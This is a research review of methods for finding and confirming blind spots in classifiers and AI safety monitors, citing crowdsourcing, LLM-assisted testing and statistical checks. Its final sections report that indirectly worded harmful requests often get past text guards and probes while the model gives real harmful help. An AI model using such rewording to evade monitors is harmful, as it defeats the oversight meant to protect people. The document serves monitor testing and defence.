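In an early search of this kind, called Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues tested two web filters, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit the addresses of web pages that a filter would misclassify. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents more for each page that fooled the filter. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, judged what each page contained.

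The researchers had to revise the design several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for a judge's decision on the pages they submitted, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed workers the filter's classification immediately and let them decide whether to submit the page. This brought in the wrong kind of error because harmless pages vastly outnumber hateful ones, so workers found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the filter flagged than hateful pages that it passed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the filter was wrong.

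The next version split the game into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the filter passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. This was easier for workers to understand, and the system could reject many useless submissions automatically. For example, when the task was to find missed hate speech, a page that the filter clearly flagged could be rejected without a judge reading it.

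Finally, the researchers tied pay to the filter's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the filter misclassified with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one it misclassified with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for pages that the filter classified correctly but with low confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample, with equal numbers of pages from each band of the confidence scale. On hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the stratified sample. On adult content, more than 25% of submissions were errors, compared with 16% of the sample. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the filter had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified samples were near misses. If the same share holds for hate speech alone, about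 one submission in 15 (0.27 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07) was a fully confident miss, which is a high rate for errors that random reading almost never finds.

The comparison somewhat favours the workers. They saw how the filter classified each page before submitting it, so they could drop pages it got right. The 27% excludes those dropped pages, while the 9% includes every page the interns checked. A fairer comparison would measure the effort needed to find each confident error, including the time workers spent on pages they dropped.

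To see whether the errors were systematic, Attenberg and colleagues used some of the workers' finds to train a new classifier to tell misses from false alarms, then tested it on the rest. It did well, which suggests that the finds shared patterns, though it would also do well if workers had submitted many similar pages. A classifier trained on the interns' sample did worse, and neither classifier worked well on the other's cases, so the two searches found different errors.

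Paying in proportion to the filter's confidence probably doesn't reward high-confidence errors enough. If a filter's confidence is accurate, verdicts at 75% confidence are wrong 25 times as often as verdicts at 99%, yet an error at 75% pays about three-quarters as much. Workers can therefore earn money faster by looking for the easier errors. The logarithmic reward that Maurer and Bennette proposed would pay 3.3 times as much for an error at 99% as for one at 75%. But raising the reward for high-confidence errors would require more careful judges, because workers would also earn more for getting a false claim past them.

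### Giving people a rule to contradict

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had to guess where the filter was weak. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers short rules as hints about how the classifier behaves. A program derives these approximate rules by fitting a decision tree to the classifier's confident predictions. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad".

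The worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently called positive. If the review is really negative, the worker reports an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule, for example by adding that the best part was leaving the cinema. A worker who can't do this rejects the task. The rule is only an approximation, so a rewritten review counts as a find only if the classifier confidently calls it positive. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next, based on how productive each has been.

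Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text-message spam. They removed a cluster of examples from each training set to create plenty of confident errors to find. Each error found earned one point, minus the cost of the worker's action. The method's total score beat that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on spam. Errors already in the data and errors that workers wrote both contributed substantially.

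Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit algorithm. The rules themselves helped a great deal on food reviews and spam but not on film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. This means the classifier did not confidently call a review positive in about four of every ten cases where the rules predicted it would. A tester can measure this precision before hiring anyone, and should drop the rules if it is low.

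It may well be low for a modern text guard. The classifiers in this experiment added up weights for individual words, so rules about words described them fairly well. A guard built on a language model also uses word order and context, which such rules leave out.

### Lessons from an open contest

Writing new text cases is practical, but creating new photographs is much harder. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) add in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that searching the web for suitable pictures is also difficult, so the approach doesn't scale well. Their method has people describe existing images in words, then looks for images whose nearest neighbours under those descriptions differ from their nearest neighbours under the classifier's features.

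*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) announced CATS4ML, a public contest that also used existing images. Participants searched the roughly nine million photographs in Google's Open Images collection for ones that image classifiers would label wrongly. A submission earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several classifiers. The contest accepted only unaltered images because the organisers wanted errors that occur in ordinary use.

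Parrish, Hao and colleagues analysed the results in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (2024). Ten people submitted 13,683 valid image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were unique. At least 19 raters judged each pair, and the researchers accepted an answer only if 66% of them agreed. 38.5% of the pairs had no clear answer. Of the rest, 72.8% were misclassified by at least one of six classifiers and 10.8% by all six. The study had no comparison group of random photographs, so it's hard to tell how much the participants' skill contributed to these error rates.

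The contest rewarded disagreement between people and machines, which led participants to submit borderline cases. Slightly more than half of the "bird" submissions were ambiguous, including paintings of birds, mascots and roast chickens, compared with 8% for "chopsticks". People testing monitors are likely to have the same problem, and Parrish and colleagues expect more ambiguity for subjective labels such as violence. A contest could reduce ambiguity by rewarding only cases on which a large majority of judges agree.

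Participants could choose which of 23 labels to work on, and 26% of submissions were for "bird". The researchers suggest this was because bird pictures were common, easy to browse and familiar. Six labels, including "nurse" and "teacher", received 100 or fewer submissions each. An organiser who wants all topics covered therefore has to assign them or pay more for neglected ones.

The wording of the question may also affect raters' answers. The researchers asked one group whether a label applied to an image, and another group whether a machine's verdict about the label was correct. The groups' majority answers differed for 35.8% of the 8,326 image-label pairs that both judged. In nearly all of these cases, one group's majority answer was "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs got a clear yes from one group and a clear no from the other. Different people answered the two questions, so the wording may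 not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems safer to ask judges whether a request is harmful without telling them what the monitor decided.

### A language model proposes and a person decides

People can usually tell whether a test case is valid much faster than they can write one. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, use this in AdaTest, a program that has a language model write the cases. It works in a loop:

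1. The user starts a topic with a few test cases, each with the verdict the classifier should give.
2. The program shows about seven of them to a language model, GPT-3 in the experiments, and collects 25 to 150 new suggestions.
3. It runs every suggestion through the classifier and sorts them by how badly the classifier fails.
4. The user reads only the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
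5. The cases the user kept become examples for the next round.

The language model doesn't have to be very accurate, because the user discards its mistakes. Each round starts from the most serious failures so far, so the suggestions tend to move towards confident errors. In one session, the classifier correctly gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. Three accepted suggestions later, it wrongly gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a probability of 0.94.

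Ten experts tested a commercial sentiment classifier and a program that suggests the next word. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool that gives testers a grid of language skills to check and generates cases from templates. CheckList was already a strong baseline, since Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Beyond Accuracy* that people using it found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

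AdaTest also helped 24 people with no technical background find inoffensive political statements that a toxicity filter would flag. They found about ten times as many per minute with it as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice alone would account for at most a factor of 2.5.

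That experiment is the closest to testing a text guard, but it looked for false alarms. A search for misses needs a model that will write harmful requests, and many commercial models refuse to. Failures per minute is also an imperfect measure, because ten different sentences from the same blind spot count as ten failures.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++. It adds a "Not sure" option, which would have been useful in CATS4ML, and a display of all the topics the user has explored. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) test image models by retrieving pictures instead of writing cases. The user describes a group of pictures in words, and their program, AdaVision, fetches matching ones from a very large public collection for the user to label. A tester with access to a large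 archive of text could do the same.

### Writing from a theory of the error

AdaTest bases its suggestions on earlier cases and doesn't require anyone to explain why the classifier failed. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, first have a person or a language model look at a confident error and write a hypothesis about its cause, such as a particular kind of adjective. The person or model then proposes a different cause that might lead to errors nobody has found yet, and writes new labelled examples to fit each hypothesis. The researchers retrain the classifier on these examples.

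One study compared examples written by 168 people with examples written by GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, for three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether a passage answers a question. Most of the starting errors came from automated changes to words or letters. Retraining on the model's examples reduced confident errors by 22.37%, compared with 15.78% for the people's examples. The model's examples cost $46 and the people's cost $1,072.

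The model was cheaper and more consistent than people, but the two were closer in quality than those averages suggest. The averages seem to pool all the errors, which gives the most weight to the question-answering task, where errors were most numerous and people did worst. If each of the 12 combinations of task, classifier and type of automated change is weighted equally, the published error counts give a reduction in confident errors of about 23% for the model and 22% for people. People did better in 5 of the 12, including all four for the sentence-comparison task. On the question-answering task, several participants had misunderstood the instructions, and in one combination the participants' examples increased confident errors by 5.46%.

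This is only indirect evidence that either writer can find new blind spots. After retraining the classifier, the researchers counted its errors on test texts with the same kinds of automated changes, but they didn't count how many of the hypotheses were correct. Running the new examples through a monitor before any retraining would be a more informative test, because it would show which hypotheses produce confident errors.

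### Searching without people

*ProbeLLM*, released in February 2026, automates the whole process. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a tree by generating each new question from an earlier one. It favours questions whose descendants have often caused failures and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, much like the bandit in the previous section.

It also chooses between two kinds of search. For a broad search, it groups the questions asked so far, shows a language model one typical question from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. For a local search, it asks for small variations on a single question, which helps show whether a failure is part of a pattern.

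The writing model can run code and search the web to work out the correct answer, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the target's answer with it. Human auditors found that about 94% of these reference answers were correct, and they agreed with the judge in every case they checked. Wrong reference answers matter most when the target is strong. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 was also the target and failed about 29 of every 100 questions. If 6 of every 100 reference answers were wrong, up to 6 of those 29 failures could have been the writing model's mistakes.

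To group the failures, the program embeds each question together with a description of what went wrong, so two questions on the same subject can end up in different groups. Another model then names each group based on a few typical failures, plus failures at the edge of the group paired with the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. These pairs help the model avoid descriptions that are too broad. Between 32% and 51% of the failures fit into no group, depending on the target.

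For four models, the program found 10 to 19 groups of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from the original benchmarks. Each test cost less than ten cents. But the targets were general language models answering questions with checkable answers. Adapting the search to text guards would remove its most reliable component, because running code can verify a sum but not whether a request is harmful.

### Who judges the cases and what counts as new

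| Search | Who decides the correct verdict | How it handles repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the Machine | Trusted human judges | No stated rule |
| Contradict the Machine | The worker who reads or rewrites the text | Each text falls under at most one rule, but workers can write similar texts |
| CATS4ML | At least 19 raters | Organisers removed identical submissions |
| AdaTest | The user | Researchers removed near-duplicates before counting |
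| Writing from hypotheses | The person or model that wrote the example | Filters removed repeated entries |
| ProbeLLM | A model, using a reference answer checked with tools | Groups similar failures |

Having writers label their own cases takes little extra work, but a writer who has misunderstood the task will also get the labels wrong, as probably happened in the question-answering task. Whoever double-checks the cases where the classifier seems confidently wrong should therefore not see the writer's label.

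Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a paid worker who finds one page that fools the filter has a good reason to submit ten more like it. *ProbeLLM* suggests a simple scoring rule that deals with this:

U = Σₖ min(nₖ, m)

Here nₖ is the number of failures of kind k, and m is the maximum number of failures of any one kind that count towards the score. With m = 5, twenty failures of one kind score 5, while five failures in each of four kinds score 20. An organiser could pay people by the same rule, and sort the failures into kinds after the first round, when the kinds are easier to recognise.

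### What each searcher is likely to miss

People tend to find errors close to their own experience. When a bilingual tester wrote sentences to check how a translation system handles gender, all of them were about family members and jobs. With AdaTest's suggestions, the same tester covered about twice as many subjects and found 32 errors instead of 4. People also write less convincingly on behalf of groups they don't belong to. In the political experiment, some participants wrote statements for the opposing side. Reviewers from that side accepted these as things they might post only half as often as they accepted statements by their own members. If a monitor will handle requests in a particular dialect, for example, people who speak it should write some of the tests.

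Language models cover more cases but can be repetitive. Lippmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no examples because examples made its output too uniform. GPT-3.5 also missed things that people noticed. In one text, an automated change had turned "June 15" into "John 15", which a worker recognised as a Bible reference.

A more serious problem for oversight is that the writer may share the monitor's blind spots. If both come from the same base model, the writer may not think of the kinds of harm the monitor misses. The risk is greatest with a system like Anthropic's self-assessment. If a tester also used the monitor's model to write and label the test cases, a single misconception could affect every step.

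The *ProbeLLM* experiments with different question writers provide some evidence for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions, the search found 10 groups of failures in GPT-5.2. It found only 5 in a separate experiment where GPT-5.2 was probably its own tester. This is a single comparison, and the other writers may just have made more mistakes in their reference answers. Llama 3.3, the weakest of the three writers, produced the highest failure rate, 46%, which fits either explanation.

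Using a writer and a judge from different developers is an easy precaution, but models trained on similar text may still have similar gaps. People make different mistakes from models, so it's worth paying for some human searching even when a model finds more errors per dollar. People and models should search separately at first, because people who have seen the model's suggestions may look in the same places. The overlap between separate searches can also be used to estimate how many errors both have missed.

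## Confirming that a candidate blind spot is real

All of these searches produce candidates, which are groups of cases that a monitor seems to get wrong for a shared reason. A candidate can be false because the misses were grouped by chance, the labels are wrong, or the description covers many cases that the monitor handles well. Retraining a monitor to fix a false candidate wastes effort and may leave the real problem in place.

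### Misses that fall together by chance

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful messages overall. A search returns a slice of 40 scams that pose as someone the reader knows, and the monitor missed 12 of them. If these messages were no harder than any others, the chance of 12 or more misses would be

P(12 or more) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k) ≈ 0.0004, with k running from 12 to 40

This would be strong evidence if the tester had chosen the slice in advance. It is weaker if a search picked the slice as the worst of 500 that size, because any of them could have had this many misses by chance. Even if the monitor has no blind spots, the expected number of slices with 12 or more misses is about 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17% if the slices don't overlap.

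The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it when running many tests to detect whether someone has modified a language model. For 500 slices, the threshold is 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001, so 12 misses in 40 are not significant, though 13 would be.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false candidate, which is stricter than a tester needs for a shortlist. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false candidates among those accepted. With m candidates, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest probability is at most k × 0.05 / m, then accepts the k candidates with the smallest probabilities. If four of ten candidates have probabilities of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni accepts the first two and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts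 all four. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) favours the looser standard for flagging groups, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring it fine.

Both corrections require the number of tests, which testers often don't know. Chung and colleagues used a testing budget in Slice Finder partly for this reason. Clustering makes the number even harder to determine, because a program like Domino adjusts its groups until errors gather in them, without running a countable series of tests. A person who reads through errors also considers and drops many patterns without writing them down.

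If the tester checks a candidate on fresh data, they don't have to count the comparisons made during the search. Suppose they collect 40 new scams that fit the description, and the monitor misses 11. At the monitor's usual miss rate, the chance of missing 11 or more is about 0.0015. This is weaker evidence than the original 12 misses, but the tester ran only one test, so the threshold is 0.05 and the candidate passes easily. If the tester had taken ten candidates to this stage, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.005, and this one would still pass.

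*SubROC* (2025) splits the data into two parts, one for finding weak groups and one for testing them. It compares each group's score with the scores of 1,000 random subsets that have the same size and the same proportion of each true label, then corrects for the number of groups tested. With 1,000 subsets, the test can't show that a result is rarer than about one in a thousand, so a stricter significance threshold requires more subsets.

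Setting data aside works for common kinds of message. But if a kind makes up 1% of harmful messages, the tester would need about 4,000 labelled harmful messages to get 40 fresh examples. Searching unlabelled records for messages that fit the description, or writing some, usually takes less work.

A candidate that fails on fresh data may still be real. With 40 cases and a usual miss rate of 10%, the monitor has to miss at least 8 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. A slice with a true miss rate of 20% would fail this test about 44% of the time. If the harm is serious, it is worth collecting more cases before dropping the candidate.

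### Misses that are really labelling mistakes

Fresh cases don't help if the labeller makes the same mistake again. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a text guard from Astroware AI, describes a review of 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors on English test sets. The reviewers judged each one against the guard's written policy and concluded that the test set's label was wrong in 51.5% of cases. Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but 3% of the false alarms. For example, the test sets had labelled requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting the labels cut the measured miss rate of the guard's smaller model from 9.5% to 3.1%.

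The developer was judging its own product, and it reviewed only the apparent errors. If the guard and the test set both wrongly labelled a request safe, nobody reread it, so the true miss rate could be higher than 3.1%. Other reviews had less lopsided results. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a common source of training and test data for guards, and agreed with the original label 72.5% of the time. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) covers the next version of Astroware's guard, which checks answers instead of requests. It attributes 19.4% of 3,107 errors to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy.

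A few wrong labels can make a slice look like a blind spot if they share a subject. Suppose 9 of the 12 misses in the original slice turn out to be harmless messages from real relatives. That leaves 3 misses among 31 scams, or about 10%, which is the usual miss rate. The tester should have someone reread the whole slice, including the messages the monitor caught, without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The tester should also have a sample from outside the slice reread the same way, because wrong labels there distort the usual rate.

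Errors shared by several classifiers can reveal bad labels. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on texts edited to reverse the correct label. All four got the same 170 texts wrong, while about 0.14 such texts would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 170 were reviews edited from negative to positive, and the models' explanations cited leftover sarcasm or negativity, so those edits may have failed. Shared errors can also come from a shared blind spot, so they are a reason to reread a text rather than discard it.

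### Descriptions that don't match the group

Even when the misses are real, a person looking at a slice can describe it wrongly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study of how often this happens. They used a model that detects objects in ordinary photographs and planted no weaknesses in it. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. Domino chose four of the groups, PlaneSpot chose four, and the other four were random selections of the model's errors, which served as the baseline. The students didn't know which was which. For each group, they described the kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly.

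The researchers then looked for up to 40 pictures that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the same object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
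| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

Slices that looked convincing misled the students. They found the tools' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the pictures. But a good fit was almost no evidence that a description was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because, as in the zebra example, the tools pick out errors and leave out similar pictures that the model got right. Three students described each slice, and for 75% of the tools' slices at least one of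 them gave a different description from the others.

This was a small study of pictures that anyone can recognise. A long agent transcript is much harder to take in at a glance, so I expect people to misdescribe a monitor's failures at least as often. The false discovery rates in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* were much lower, between 2% and 9%, but the blind spots planted there were clear-cut in a way that those of real monitors seldom are.

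Gao and colleagues' definition of a bug includes the same requirement as the user study, that new examples fitting the description fail far more often than usual. They warn that error clusters can overfit to a few mistakes, especially when the classifier makes few errors. Their own program, AdaVision, deliberately retrieves pictures similar to earlier failures, which is a good way to find errors but would exaggerate the miss rate. A confirming test should therefore search for new examples using only the description.

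Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, show how a plausible description of errors can mislead. They studied a program that answers questions about a passage of text. In 192 of its errors, the program had picked the wrong item of the right type, such as the wrong person's name. Several experts had suspected that such "distractors" were a weakness. But the program was right 79% of the time when the passage contained a possible distractor, compared with 80% for all questions with that sort of answer. The description therefore fitted many correct answers as well as the errors.

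### Testing the description and the cause

Before collecting any new cases, the tester should write down a description of the candidate blind spot that someone else could apply. When Wu and colleagues gave experts the same description of an error type from a published analysis, the groups of errors the experts assembled ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. "Asks for money and claims to come from a relative or friend" is a better description than "has a personal tone". If two people often disagree when they use the description to sort the same sample, the description needs rewriting.

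Next, the tester collects cases that fit the rule, labels them without looking at the monitor's verdicts, and counts the misses. Cases from real records give the best estimate of the miss rate. Cases written for the test are a fallback because they tend to be unusually hard.

This can confirm that the monitor does badly on a kind of message, but it can't show why. Scams that pose as a relative also tend to be short, informal and free of links, and any of these properties could be why the filter misses them. Unlike clustering, a matched pair can separate properties that occur together, because the tester changes one and keeps the rest the same.

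For each of the 40 fresh scams, the tester could write a version that asks for the same sum for the same reason, at about the same length and in equally informal language, but claims to come from a company. Both versions are harmful. Suppose the monitor misses 11 of the originals and 3 of the matched versions:

| | Company version missed | Company version caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative version missed** | 2 | 9 |
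| **Relative version caught** | 1 | 28 |

Only the ten pairs with different verdicts matter for the comparison. If the supposed sender made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would be 22/1,024, or about 2%. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the claim to be a relative causes misses. If the monitor had missed the company versions just as often, the group could still be a blind spot, but the developer would have to look for another cause.

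In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show how often a pattern in the data fails such a test. Their program looks for surface patterns that go with a particular label and keeps those that also appear in held-out data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and the program measures how much the classifier's prediction shifts. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns, nine affected a classifier built on the language model BERT and six affected one built on RoBERTa. One pattern was "always" or "every" in one sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the other. It had ten times the usual odds of appearing with a contradiction, yet removing it had no reliable effect on either classifier.

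A different kind of pair, with one harmful and one safe version, can show whether a monitor is responding to the right text. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes 332 pairs of answers to the same request, where one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. An early version of the guard flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in the remaining 13.9%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so about 40 words or word-pieces before the harm began. Its flags evidently depended mostly on the request, not the answer.

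### When matched pairs mislead

Edits often change more than the tester intended. In *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), six language models tried to make minimal edits to medical cases that would change the correct answer. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts were valid. Most of the failures didn't change the answer, and about a quarter changed too much of the case. Checking the edits can improve their quality considerably. UNMASK uses a program to confirm that the pattern is gone and a second language model to confirm that the meaning is the same. In an audit of 100 edits that passed, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava still caution that an edit can't hold every other property fixed, and that their program often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

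*RATE* (2024) measures unwanted changes by having a language model rewrite a text to change one property, then rewrite the result to change it back. If the monitor scores the twice-rewritten texts differently from the originals, the rewriting itself affects the score. In the scam example, the tester could turn each company version back into a message from a relative. If the monitor catches most of these twice-rewritten messages, the difference in the original pairs may have come from the rewriter's polished style.

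Both halves of a pair should come from the same writer. Astroware trained its guard on pairs whose safe and harmful answers came from different language models. The share of test pairs it got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. The company thinks the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' writing apart.

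### Recording a confirmed blind spot

A record should contain enough for someone else to repeat the test. For the scam example, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Asks for money and claims to come from a relative or friend |
| Size | 12 of 400 randomly chosen harmful messages: 3% (95% interval 2% to 5%) |
| Miss rate | 11 of 40 fresh cases: 27.5% (95% interval 16% to 43%), against 10% overall |
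| Matched pairs | 3 of 40 company versions missed |
| Confidence | 9 of the 11 misses scored below 0.05 |
| Search | About 500 slices examined, one tested on fresh cases |
| Monitor | Name, version, threshold and date of the test |

The miss rate should come from the fresh cases alone. The search selected the original slice for its many misses, so its 30% is probably too high. The interval is wide because there are only 40 cases, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many.

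The scores of the misses show whether this is a confident blind spot or a weakness that a lower threshold would fix.

If a monitor runs on another company's language model, the version name may not be enough to identify what was tested, since the provider can change the model without announcing it. The tester can keep the 40 cases and their matched versions and run them again whenever the monitor's behaviour seems to have changed. Once a developer has trained on those cases, a better score on them no longer shows that the blind spot is gone, so the tester has to collect new ones.

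## Searching text guards and activation probes

Text guards and activation probes closely resemble the classifiers that earlier search methods targeted, so most of those methods work on them unchanged. Both take fairly short inputs, return a score and provide an embedding, which is the last hidden layer for a guard and the activations themselves for a probe. A tester can run Domino on a guard's labelled errors, or a bandit search on a week of confident "safe" verdicts.

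It is harder to tell whether a miss found by a search matters. A guard usually protects a model that already refuses many harmful requests, and a request the guard misses does little damage if the model refuses it.

### Misses on requests the model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured recall separately on the requests a model answers and those it refuses. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, so a recall of 0.9 means a miss rate of 10%.

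Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, which differ only in how openly they state the aim. One version was always the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two people checked 100 of these sets and judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit but often rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so comparisons with the indirect version are the most reliable.

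Karne then sent every version to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave harmful help. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Two automatic graders compared those answers with the original request and both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344, which indicates that the model was mostly giving real help rather than harmless replies to milder questions.

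The study covered seven monitors: four text guards, two activation probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and known harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives each monitor's recall on the indirect versions and how many of the 344 requests got past it in a version the model answered.

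| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Passed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.67 | 0.21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.71 | 0.22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.66 | 0.24 | 261 |

All seven monitors did worse on the requests the model answered. An ordinary benchmark of plainly worded requests would not show this, since Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the plainly worded versions and Qwen3Guard 99%.

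Many of these misses are confident. Karne also tried thresholds loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 still passed 272 of the 344 requests, scoring them as less harmful than one in ten harmless prompts. WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39, so most of them were closer to the original threshold, though catching them would mean ten times as many false alarms. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard are hardly usable as a measure of confidence. They bunch so close to 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

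The text guards may catch fewer of the answered requests simply because the model answers milder ones, so Karne compared recall within each harm category. Pooled across the four guards, recall was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones in all eight categories. Severity also can't explain why a guard flags the blunt version of a request but passes the indirect version. When Karne repeated the text-guard test with a different target model, Qwen3-32B, the gap nearly vanished for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect versions. That guard still passed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B refused when blunt and answered when softer.

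Karne argues that a guard's misses matter only when the model answers the request. This is slightly too strong, because operators also use flags to notice people who keep trying, and a request that the model refuses today may get an answer after the next update. But misses on answered requests clearly deserve priority, and a tester with live logs can pick them out because the logs show whether the model answered. A search that used refusals as labels would find real errors, since a request that the guard passed and the model refused is probably a miss, but it would overlook the more harmful misses, where the model answered.

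### Why guards and probes depend on wording

Karne looked for an explanation in the target model's activations. Subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts gives a direction, and a request's position along it is the model's "harm reading". Among the indirect versions, the requests that the model refused averaged 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary harmless prompts, while those it answered averaged only 1.2. Latent Guard uses the same reading and flags anything above 2.1. A monitor built on the model's own activations can therefore fail on the same requests as the model, because both depend on a signal that weakens when requests are worded less directly.

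To test the cause, Karne altered the activations inside Qwen3Guard and left the text alone. The average shift in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request gives an "explicitness" direction e. If the average size of that shift is s, the test replaces each activation h with

h + α × s × e

With α = 1, this adds one full step from indirect to blunt. Karne computed the direction from half the requests and applied it to the indirect versions of the other half, using only requests that the target model answers. The table gives the share that Qwen3Guard flagged.

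| What Karne added | No shift | Half a step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness direction | 26% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness direction from harmless requests only | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of the same size | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because Karne derived that direction from harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels. The direction therefore contains no information about harm, yet it had nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Steering with this direction separates bluntness from harm better than comparing a matched pair of texts could, though not perfectly. For example, the indirect versions were longer than the blunt ones, so the direction may carry some information about length. Karne also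 steered only one guard.

Other studies of probes point to similar shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent and kept the grammar. The probes still flagged most of these sentences, but far fewer once a language model had rephrased them. They had evidently learned how instructions in the harmful dataset were phrased. Probes in commercial use are trained on much broader data, so their failures are probably less extreme.

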